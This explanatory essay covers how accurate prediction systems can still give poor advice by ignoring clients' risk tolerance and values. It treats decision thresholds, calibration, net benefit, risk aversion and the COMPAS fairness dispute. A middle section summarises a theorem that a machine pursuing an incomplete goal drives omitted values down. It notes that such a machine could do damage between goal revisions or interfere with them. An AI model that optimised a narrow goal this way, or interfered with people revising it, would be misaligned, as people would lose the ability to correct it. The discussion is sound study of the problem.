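# AI advice that predicts accurately but ignores the client's risk tolerance and values

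## What a prediction system minimises and what a client wants

A prediction system is a computer program that uses past cases to estimate something nobody yet knows, such as whether a spot on a scan is cancer, what a fund will return, or whether a defendant will come back to court for trial. Its developers train it to minimise its errors. Doctors, financial advisers and judges base advice or decisions on its output. The client, the person whose interests the advice should serve, cares about accuracy but also about how bad each kind of error would be and how much risk is worth taking. (A court has no single client; the judge applies the aims of the law.) A client can therefore have good reason to reject advice from an accurate system.

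Suppose two patients have the same scan, and a system correctly puts the chance of cancer at 15% for both. One fears a missed tumour and would accept almost any procedure to rule it out, while the other fears needless surgery and would rather wait. If the system recommends further investigation only above 20%, it advises both to do nothing, which suits only the patient who fears surgery. A cut-off of 10% would send both for a biopsy, which suits only the patient who fears a missed tumour. Greater accuracy would not solve this unless the system could be nearly certain about each scan, because the patients do not disagree about the odds. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article on the work of the ethicist Kathleen Creel, describes both kinds of patient. It also explains that hospital doctors usually see the recommendation but not the probability or cut-off behind it.

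### How training works

Training starts with cases whose answers are already known. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, uses the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Scans with later biopsy results would also work. Each case has a description (the readings or the image) and a label (electron or proton, cancer or no cancer). The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns each description into a guess. A loss function scores the guess against the label, with lower scores for better guesses. The computer averages the scores over all the cases, changes the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the average, and repeats this many times. The developers then check the model on cases not used in training, since a model can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

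The loss function determines what a model predicts. Squared error is (y − f)², where y is the true value and f is the guess. The guess that minimises it is the average outcome among cases with the same description, so the output is a single number, such as an expected return of 5%. For a yes-or-no question, developers can use cross-entropy, which is −log(p) when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not, where p is the model's probability for the event. The ideal model under this loss gives the event's true probability. To turn that probability into a yes-or-no label, someone then picks a cut-off, and the program prints "cancer" for everything above it.

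Cross-entropy penalises equally large errors in either direction by the same amount. A model that gives a patient with cancer a 10% probability of having it incurs a loss of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), and so does a model that gives a healthy patient 90%. The two mistakes have very different consequences for the patients. Penalising them equally doesn't make the probabilities less accurate, because the model with the correct probabilities still has the lowest average loss. But the probabilities don't reflect how much harm either mistake would do, so whoever acts on them has to weigh that separately.

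To weigh a prediction against their own risk tolerance, a client needs calibrated probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of the 100 days for which she gave a 20% chance of rain. A model can do well on other measures without being calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures, including one that looks only at ranking: how often a model gives a higher probability to a patient with the disease than to a patient without it. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, ranks such pairs correctly 91% of the time. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but no woman, however high her real risk, would then reach the level at which surgeons advise advanced surgery. Developers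 can also upset calibration by training on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases, as they commonly do. The model then overestimates the risk of a rare disease until someone corrects for its real frequency.

### From prediction to recommendation

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for a standard machine-learning library, separates prediction from decision with the weather. The chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical question. Whether to take an umbrella is a decision, and two people with the same forecast can decide differently, depending on how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying the thing. The probability at which a person or a program switches from one action to the other is the decision threshold.

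Without perfect knowledge, any threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast. A false negative is a missed case, such as the detector staying silent during a fire. With a given model, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, gives figures from a large screening project in the Philippines. Raising the threshold on the software's score from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but it also increased the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. These figures are rough because most people with a negative reading never had the laboratory test. Whether the additional tests saved justify the additional missed cases is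 a value judgement.

Clinicians rarely regard the two errors as equally bad, and they disagree about how much worse one is than the other. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues describe thresholds that clinicians from different countries would accept, ranging from 5% (up to 19 needless operations per useful one) to 40% (up to three for every two). For a woman with a 15% probability, one competent surgeon would therefore choose the advanced operation and another the conservative one, and both could believe the model. This is why Van Calster and colleagues hold that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model to make decisions.

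Someone who has never met the client often picks the threshold. Scikit-learn uses 0.5 unless the programmer changes it. Its manual warns that this default suits few real uses, and shows a model for an insurance company where the best threshold, by the company's own measure of gain, was around 0.02. The maker of a medical product may fix the threshold for every user. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evaluated chest X-ray software in routine hospital use. The maker counted scores above 50 out of 100 as positive, and the researchers could not see any score of 50 or below, so they could not work out how another threshold would have performed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* (2026) evaluated dental software that reports probabilities. When the manufacturer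 did not provide a threshold on request, the researchers chose "more than 50%" themselves.

A cutoff of 0.5 on a calibrated probability treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, even though it looks neutral. If the score is not a probability, 0.5 has no fixed meaning. In a South African comparison of 12 commercial tuberculosis products that Chen and colleagues cite, the share of cases caught at a cutoff of 0.5 ranged from under half to 89.1%, depending on the product.

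In other settings, an institution decides how to act on a prediction. Epic, a maker of electronic medical records, sells a score from 0 to 100 that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation but lets each health system choose its own. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied the threshold of 25 to 31,951 hospital stays and found that it would have caught 62% of sepsis cases, with about six false alerts for every true one. Some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a handbook for those courts, the score alone is not a recommendation. Local policymakers draw up a grid that matches scores to conditions of release, such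 as monthly check-ins, and the judge makes the decision.

### What the client brings

Decision analysts also measure what the client wants, using utility, a number for how good an outcome is to a given person. Utility need not be proportional to the outcome's size, and a hundred dollars does more for someone behind on the rent than for a millionaire. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to measure utility in medicine. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living some years in poor health for certain and a gamble with probability p of living the same years in good health and probability 1 − p of death. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.9, that state of poor health has a utility of 0.9 for that person, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for good health. Someone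 else with the same illness might have no preference at p = 0.6. The method is slow, and answers shift with how the interviewer frames the question.

Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept a chance of a bad outcome for a chance of a better one. A salesman who prefers a low salary with a large possible bonus has more risk tolerance than a colleague who prefers a steady wage. Risk capacity is how much loss a person's circumstances allow them to bear. Morningstar's *Risk Tolerance and Risk Capacity* describes home buyers who stay calm when markets swing but have little capacity for loss because they need their down payment in a year. Stocks have lost money over about 20% of twelve-month periods, and a loss would force these buyers to change their plans.

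Even an accurate forecast of returns leaves out both the client's risk tolerance and their risk capacity, meaning their ability to bear losses. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* (2017) illustrates the difference with an imaginary investor, Christy, who invests $1 million for ten years and will not need the money at the end. Only her tolerance matters. If she instead had to spend the whole sum on a single purchase after ten years, her tolerance would be the same, but the right portfolio would change, slowly at first and then fast, until in the last days she should hold almost no risk. The essay rates capacity as more important than tolerance for most investors, and more neglected because it is harder to measure.

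### Four places where the gap can enter

Advice from an accurate system can go wrong for its client in four places: the threshold, the spread of outcomes behind an average, the target, and aims that nobody gave the system.

An average leaves out the spread of outcomes, which can matter a great deal. A fund that returns 5% every year has the same average return as one that either gains 45% or loses 35%, with equal chances. A model trained on squared error will correctly predict 5% for both, but home buyers who need their deposit next year can use only the first. Duarte and colleagues point out that this kind of training yields only a point estimate; a developer who wants the spread has to model the whole distribution of outcomes.

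The target is the outcome that the system learns to predict, and developers tend to choose one that has already been recorded. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the example of predictive policing. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the models learn from arrest records, which track police activity more closely than they track crime. Areas with heavy policing produce more arrests, the model marks them as high-risk, more officers go there, and the next year's data confirm the forecast. Such a model could predict arrests perfectly and still send patrols to the wrong streets, and changing the threshold for marking an area as high-risk would not fix this.

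Other aims never enter the prediction. A person with a clean record who faces a charge of first-degree violence will score very low on the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the chances of a missed court date or a new offence and takes little account of how grave the present charge is. APPR notes that many jurisdictions therefore add guidance telling judges to consider stricter conditions. Kidney medicine had a harder case. For years the standard equation for kidney function included an adjustment for whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to the laboratory measurement. From 2020 major hospitals began to challenge it, partly because it could delay a transplant, and, as Yu and colleagues recount, a national task force recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance against equity. Making accuracy the thing to optimise had been a value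 judgement all along. (What equity requires of a score is a dispute of its own.)

### The incomplete objective

AI researchers know a broader version of this problem, in which people give a machine a goal that covers only part of what they want. The stock example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. A person cares about L features of the world, but the machine's goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so more of one feature leaves less for another.

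The paper's example is a site that recommends content. The person's utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of the features' squares cannot exceed 100, so utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. A machine that pursues only revenue and engagement drives diversity and well-being to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and utility at about 14.1, so a site that began at 18 ends up worse off. The paper also proves that, under stated conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any fixed incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. One of those conditions is that the omitted features can fall far enough.

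That result concerns machines that keep acting on the world, whereas most prediction systems only answer questions. A cancer model with a badly chosen threshold gives some patients the wrong advice at a fairly steady rate, but it doesn't drive anything to its minimum. Predictive policing is somewhere in between, because its forecasts help to produce next year's data. A more modest conclusion does apply to prediction systems, which is that better optimisation does not protect an aim missing from the objective.

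LaCroix argues that a system can serve one party's objectives well and another's badly, so "aligned" means little until someone says with whom. Yu and colleagues describe a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose parents ask about growth hormone. Even if everyone accepts the same estimate of how much he would grow, the boy may think two extra centimetres worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor weighs rare side effects against little or no gain in height, and the insurer may see it differently again.

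### Language models

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do more than predict. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In a second stage, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers, and further training steers the model towards what these raters preferred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, relied on only about 40 contractors, according to Yu and colleagues. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the same sequence, with a second stage that aims at the values in a written constitution and partly relies on crowd workers to choose between answers. When such a model gives a patient or an investor bad advice, poor prediction is therefore only one possible cause. The model may have the odds right but apply an attitude to risk that it learned from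 the raters or the developer. LaCroix argues that training on human feedback, as developers mostly practise it, pulls a model towards average preferences, and neither of the two patients with the 15% scan has average preferences.

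## The decision theory of thresholds and risk aversion

The two patients with the 15% scan need different decision thresholds, and a short formula gives the right one for each. It uses the harm from a false positive, C_FP, and the harm from a false negative, C_FN, as the patient sees them. Any harm counts, including pain, worry and lost years of life.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability of disease. A patient who acts, for instance by having a biopsy, makes a mistake only if there is no disease. That has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting (the average over many people in the same position) is (1 − p) × C_FP. A patient who waits makes a mistake only if there is disease, so the expected cost of waiting is p × C_FN. Acting costs less when

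p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the patient only has to say how many needless biopsies would be as bad as one missed cancer.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975, in terms of benefit and harm (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018). The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment makes a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it makes a healthy one. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), the same formula with B in place of C_FN and H in place of C_FP.

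If the patient who fears a missed tumour thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, that patient's threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If the patient who fears surgery thinks a miss is only 1.5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The table shows their expected losses, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Patient | Threshold | Expected cost of biopsy | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
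|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a missed tumour | 5% | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 | Biopsy |
| Fears surgery | 40% | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 | Wait |

A program built to be right as often as possible would recommend a biopsy only when the probability of a tumour exceeds 50%. It would tell both patients to wait, because 85 of every 100 people with this scan are healthy. That advice more than triples the expected loss for the patient who fears a missed tumour. Sending everyone for a biopsy would nearly quadruple the expected loss for the patient who fears surgery. The two patients disagree only when the probability is between 5% and 40%. Below that range both would wait, and above it both would want the biopsy.

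### What goes into the costs

Each cost in the threshold formula is the difference between the result of a mistake and the result of the right decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives illustrative costs for four outcomes: 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a disease that is detected and treated, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. A miss therefore costs 95 − 15 = 80 more than a detection, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%. Using the full 95 instead of 80 would give 5%, but that would assume treatment removes all the harm of the disease.

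The risk threshold for treatment also depends on how well the treatment works. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking above a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would drop to 5% with no change in anyone's values. Two doctors may therefore have different thresholds because they disagree about how well the drug works, even if they agree entirely about what matters to the patient.

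Djulbegovic and colleagues work through an example from a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a blood clot. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold for taking the drug is 0.048/0.812, or a 5.9% risk of another clot. Among 1,000 people at that risk, the drug would prevent about 48 clots and cause about 48 bleeds. For a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times as bad as a bleed, near one extreme of what surveys have found, the threshold is 0.3%. Even with a perfect forecast, a patient with a 3% risk should refuse the drug if they think the two are equally bad, but take it if they think a clot is 22 times worse.

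This case also shows how the formula can go wrong. The original model requires the probability of disease to be separate from the harm that the disease does. If an analyst counts the next clot both as the disease and as the harm that treatment prevents, the chance of a clot enters the calculation twice, once as the probability and once in the benefit of treatment. The threshold is then 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or 83%, and no guideline recommends anything like that. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this error by treating the predisposition to clots as a certain diagnosis and setting a threshold on the risk of recurrence.

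A doctor can often order another test before treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two. Suppose treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, so that the treatment threshold without a test is 10%. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of sick patients, clears 80% of healthy ones, and does a twentieth as much harm as needless treatment. The same kind of calculation as before gives a testing threshold of 3% and a test-treatment threshold of 44%. A patient with a 15% probability of disease should therefore be tested first, but without the test would have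 been treated immediately. A safer or more reliable test would widen the range in which testing is best.

People often depart from these rules. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors treat at probabilities above or below those the formula gives, and some evidence fits regret-based theories better than expected utility theory. The rule can still be good advice, since its purpose is to find the best choice given how bad each outcome would be for the patient, but these departures make it harder to infer the patient's values from what a patient or doctor chooses. The original model also left those values implicit. A doctor could fill in B and H from trial results, such as deaths avoided and complications caused, without asking the patient how bad each outcome would be.

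### Judging a model by the decisions it supports

Accuracy, the share of cases in which a model gives the right answer, builds in one particular answer to the question of costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restate a proof that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost when both errors cost the same. In criminal sentencing, this would make a wrongful imprisonment exactly as bad as a wrongful release. In prostate cancer it would make the harm of needless treatment, which can include erectile dysfunction, half as bad as death. (A man whose tumour doctors find and treat bears that harm too, so a miss costs a death minus the harm of treatment. The two errors then cost the same only if the harm is half as bad as death.)

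Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a yes-or-no test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 200 patients, 80 of whom are ill. The test is right about those 80 and about the 780 healthy patients it does not flag, so its accuracy is 86%. A program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate but would miss all 100 ill patients.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that takes the costs into account without a long interview about utilities. They started from the threshold and worked backwards. A man who would accept a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 20% or more, but not below it, has shown that he thinks a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. That ratio then sets the price of a false positive. For n patients and a threshold t, the net benefit of a model is

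TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of true positives (sick patients whom the model flags) and FP is the number of false positives. Vickers and colleagues compare it with a wine importer's profit. The importer buys in euros and sells in dollars, and needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. Here t/(1 − t) is the exchange rate between false alarms and detected cases.

At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms cancel one detected case, so the test in the example has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.120/9, or 0.067. That is as good as finding 67 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. At a 40% threshold, three false alarms cancel two detected cases, so the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.080 = 0. Flagging nobody also has a net benefit of zero, so a patient with a 40% threshold gains nothing from the test. The program that flagged nobody is worse than the test for a patient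 with a 10% threshold, even though it was more accurate.

The test is worth following for anyone whose threshold lies between 2.5% and 40%, because 20 of the 800 unflagged patients (2.5%) and 80 of the 200 flagged patients (40%) are ill. Whatever the result, someone with a threshold of 1% should have the biopsy, since even an unflagged patient's risk is higher than that, and someone with a threshold of 50% should refuse it. A decision curve shows this by plotting net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues stress that the curve is a research tool for judging whether a model is worth using, and that doctors should not use it directly to decide for a patient.

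The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows how much the comparison with treating everyone can matter. In a study of 894 women, at the usual 10% threshold, it flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones and missed 20 malignant ones. Van Calster and colleagues calculate a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, because nearly half the women had malignant tumours and a 10% threshold counts one missed malignant tumour as heavily as nine needless operations. That small difference is equivalent to avoiding 13 needless advanced operations for every 100 women in the study. The model spared 296 women such an operation, and subtracting nine for each of the 20 missed tumours leaves 116.

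In the same study, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, calibration improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The scan example shows why. With a threshold of 5%, a model that correctly gives everyone with that scan a 15% risk flags them all and is wrong about 85 in 100, whereas a model that wrongly gives them all 1% flags nobody and is right about 85 in 100.

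Statisticians call a measure proper if no model can be expected to beat the one with the correct probabilities. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance in the *Lancet Digital Health*, checks 32 measures for two qualities: whether the measure is proper, and whether it either measures only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures have both qualities and 14 have one. Only the popular F1 score, which ignores healthy patients whom the model correctly classifies, has neither. The guidance recommends reporting how well a model ranks patients, a plot of its calibration, its net benefit or a similar measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the probabilities it gave to people with and without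 the disease.

Machine learning practice differed from this in 2024. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three conferences that year. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, with a share of over 50%, while ranking measures were most common at the health conference. Measures that score probabilities were rare at all three. Most of these researchers probably trained their models with cross-entropy, which is such a measure, and then used accuracy to choose between the finished models.

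### What an average leaves out

A scan result has only two possible truths behind it, so the probability of cancer describes the uncertainty completely. Years of life are different, because many different prospects share the same average. For an outcome y and a guess f, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (y − f)² = variance of y + (mean of y − f)²

The expected squared error of a prediction f is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared difference between f and their mean. The variance measures how spread out the outcomes are around their mean, and it doesn't depend on f. The squared difference is zero when f equals the mean, so training on squared error leads a model to predict the average outcome.

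Suppose a patient must choose between a drug that gives six more years of life for certain and an operation with an even chance of 14 years or none. A model trained on squared error correctly predicts six years for the drug and seven for the operation, so an adviser who recommends the option with the higher number will recommend the operation. Everyone who has the operation lives either seven years more or seven years less than predicted. The average squared error is therefore 49, and any other single prediction would make it larger.

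Many patients would prefer the drug. Economists describe such a preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, so that the first few years count for more than later ones. If utility is the square root of years, for example, the drug's utility is √6, or 2.45. The operation's expected utility is half of √14, or 1.87, which is the utility of 3.5 years for certain. This patient would choose any guaranteed period longer than 3.5 years over the operation, and the drug's six years are well above that. Less risk-averse patients may also prefer the drug. If utility is years raised to some power, where 1 means indifference to risk and 0.5 is the square root, the patient prefers the drug at any power below about 0.82.

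Other patients would be right to choose the operation. Someone whose only wish is to live ten more years to see a child grow up has no chance with the drug and an even chance with the operation. Applying the same deduction for risk to every patient would therefore replace one kind of bad advice with another. An adviser needs to know both the distribution of outcomes and the patient's utility.

The average may be the right guide for whoever pays for the treatment. If 1,000 patients have the operation and their results are independent, they will live close to 7,000 years in total, against 6,000 with the drug. A health service that counts only total years faces hardly any risk and would favour the operation, but each patient still faces an even chance of dying at once. The average return may likewise be all that matters to an investor who makes many small, unrelated bets, but not to one who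 puts a whole pension into a single fund.

Risk aversion also changes the threshold for treatment. Suppose a drastic treatment leaves a patient with nine years of life whether or not they have the disease. Without it, a healthy patient lives 16 years and a sick one lives one year. A false positive loses 16 − 9 = 7 years and a false negative loses 9 − 1 = 8, so the threshold is 7/15, or 47%. If utility is the square root of years lived, a false positive loses 4 − 3 = 1 unit of utility and a false negative loses 3 − 1 = 2, so the threshold is 33%. When the probability of disease is 40%, a patient who cares only about average years should refuse the treatment, and a risk-averse patient with this utility should accept it.

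Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) reach this result in general in *Risk Preferences*. Risk aversion lowers the thresholds for both testing and treatment, compared with indifference to risk, because an effective treatment removes the worst outcome, being ill and untreated. Caution leads to more medicine in this example because the treatment works like insurance. This holds when the only doubt is about the diagnosis. *Threshold analysis* (2017) points out that the classic rule leaves out the risk that the treatment fails. An operation that may kill the patient is itself a gamble, so risk aversion can count against it, as it did in the choice between 14 years and none.

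### When the objective omits an aim

The calculations so far have included everything the client cares about, even if they gave some of it the wrong weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about a machine whose goal includes only some of the things a person values.

The theorem assumes that the person's utility rises with every feature, and that the machine's score on its goal rises with every feature the goal covers. Each feature has a minimum value. Every feature also uses up some limited resource, so past a certain point one can grow only if another shrinks. The theorem further assumes that the machine eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible score on its goal.

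The central condition is that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a compact set, which here means a set that is bounded and includes its own edges. A change that goes far enough in any direction then becomes either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns can bring this about. The paper defines a feature's sensitivity as the extra utility from the feature relative to the extra resources it takes. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as a feature grows, the features contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and an increase in any feature always uses at least some minimum of resources.

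For any level of utility, however low, the machine will end up at or below it if at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor. The achievable states that give the person at least that much utility form a compact set, so one of them has the highest score on the machine's goal. Lowering an omitted feature slightly from that state, and spending the freed resources on a feature that the goal covers, raises the score further. The machine can therefore score higher than any of those states allows, and if it keeps improving its score, it must eventually leave them for good. The proof doesn't depend on how the machine searches, so a better search method doesn't help. The low floor is also necessary, because without it a machine could pursue some incomplete goal to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to a decent level.

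The harm an incomplete goal does depends heavily on the floor, the lowest level to which the neglected attributes can fall. Suppose the recommendation site that pursues only revenue and engagement starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the site ends up worse off. If they can't fall below 4, revenue and engagement rise to about 5.8 each, and the site's utility ends at about 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. An incomplete goal is therefore not always harmful. Even when it is, the paper's simulation shows utility rising at first and falling later, so good early results are weak evidence that a goal is complete enough.

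The paper offers two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain on the machine's goal is a real gain for the person. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the site would end at about 19.5. But people leave features out partly because they can't list or measure them, and it is hard to hold something constant without knowing what it is.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the goal at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine can waste resources, because it could do great damage in the first interval, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, the person can keep choosing the currently most sensitive features, and utility rises as long as the machine changes the world slowly enough between revisions and doesn't interfere with them. Combining the two remedies, with a goal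 at each step made up of the most and the least sensitive features, leads to the best achievable state. The proofs also require returns to diminish smoothly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both remedies would be hard to build.

The remedies also suggest that systems that only give advice could benefit from checking regularly whether the client's aims have changed. A financial adviser who asks this every year can revise the goal before the old one does much damage. Changing a threshold would not achieve this, because it only changes the weight given to errors that someone has already identified.

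### When accurate prediction is enough

A model that gives correct probabilities for the outcome the client cares about doesn't need, as an input, how much the client loses from each kind of error. Each client can apply their own threshold to the same probability and get the best available decision. Developers can therefore reasonably train for accurate probabilities first and bring in the client's values afterwards. Flores and colleagues show that two standard loss functions fit this approach well. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of a model's probabilities, reflects clients' average loss across every possible ratio of losses from the two kinds of error. Cross-entropy does the same but gives more weight to extreme ratios, where one error is far worse than the other.

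An average over all clients can hide a poor result for some of them. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score includes trade-offs between false positives and false negatives that no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues responded with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. Weighting the training loss by how much each kind of error harms the client may also help an imperfect model, though it would not improve a perfect one.

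The probabilities have to be calibrated, even when a model ranks patients well. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a comparison of two models for prostate cancer. The first ranked a man with cancer above a man without it 67% of the time and the second did so 61% of the time, but the first model's probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A clinic could not tell from either fact which model to use.

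Calibration is measured across groups, so a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about each patient's risk. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 15% risk of cancer, and 15 of them turn out to have it. If half of the patients really had a 5% risk and the other half 25%, because of some difference that the model ignores, the 15% figure is calibrated but wrong for everyone. Patients with a 10% threshold would all have the biopsy, though those with a 5% risk would do better to wait. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as unachievable in practice, so more accurate prediction often improves decisions, even for clients who know exactly what they want.

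Sometimes a recommendation alone is enough. If the probability that a tumour is malignant is 2% or 70%, it lies outside the range of thresholds that clinicians gave for ADNEX, so the choice among those thresholds makes no difference. A recommendation is also enough if all clients give the same relative weight to false positives and false negatives, and the developer has used that weight. For outcomes such as years of life or investment returns, clients need the whole distribution, unless they are indifferent to risk or every option carries the same risk.

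Patients cannot simply act on their own thresholds when resources are limited. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds, admitting one patient may mean refusing another. Flores and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of decision, in which the hospital needs to rank its patients well and the number of beds in effect sets the threshold.

Finally, a prediction may change the outcome it predicts. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if it ranks them well and is well calibrated after a hospital adopts it. For example, a model might wrongly predict that patients with a certain kind of tumour will die soon even with treatment. If doctors trust it and stop treating those patients, most of the patients will die, and the predictions will match the hospital's records. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes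 with and without the model.

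## Why one accurate risk score cannot meet every standard of fairness

Patients can each apply their own threshold to an accurate probability, but a court uses the same scoring system for thousands of defendants, who can reasonably ask whether it treats them equally. In 2016 this question became a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Defendants answered a questionnaire at the jail, and the software produced scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

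### What each side found

The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and matched them with later criminal records. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a reoffender is anyone with a new arrest within two years, apart from traffic tickets and some other minor matters. A medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's counts give these rates:

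| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders scored medium or high) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders scored low) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the errors fell unfairly on Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Both described the data correctly. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that reoffending rates were also similar at individual scores. Among defendants who scored seven,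 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

ProPublica mistakenly dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years but kept reoffenders whom it could not follow for that long. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, corrected this, and the overall reoffending rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The percentages in the last row of the table are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

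### Three standards

Calibration within groups requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in every group. If a score is calibrated and 60% of white defendants who score seven reoffend, then 60% of Black defendants who score seven do too. Otherwise, a judge who knew a defendant's race would have a reason to interpret the same score differently. Northpointe used a similar test, predictive parity, which requires the people above a threshold to reoffend at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score can fail this test because the people above the threshold may have higher scores in one group than in another.

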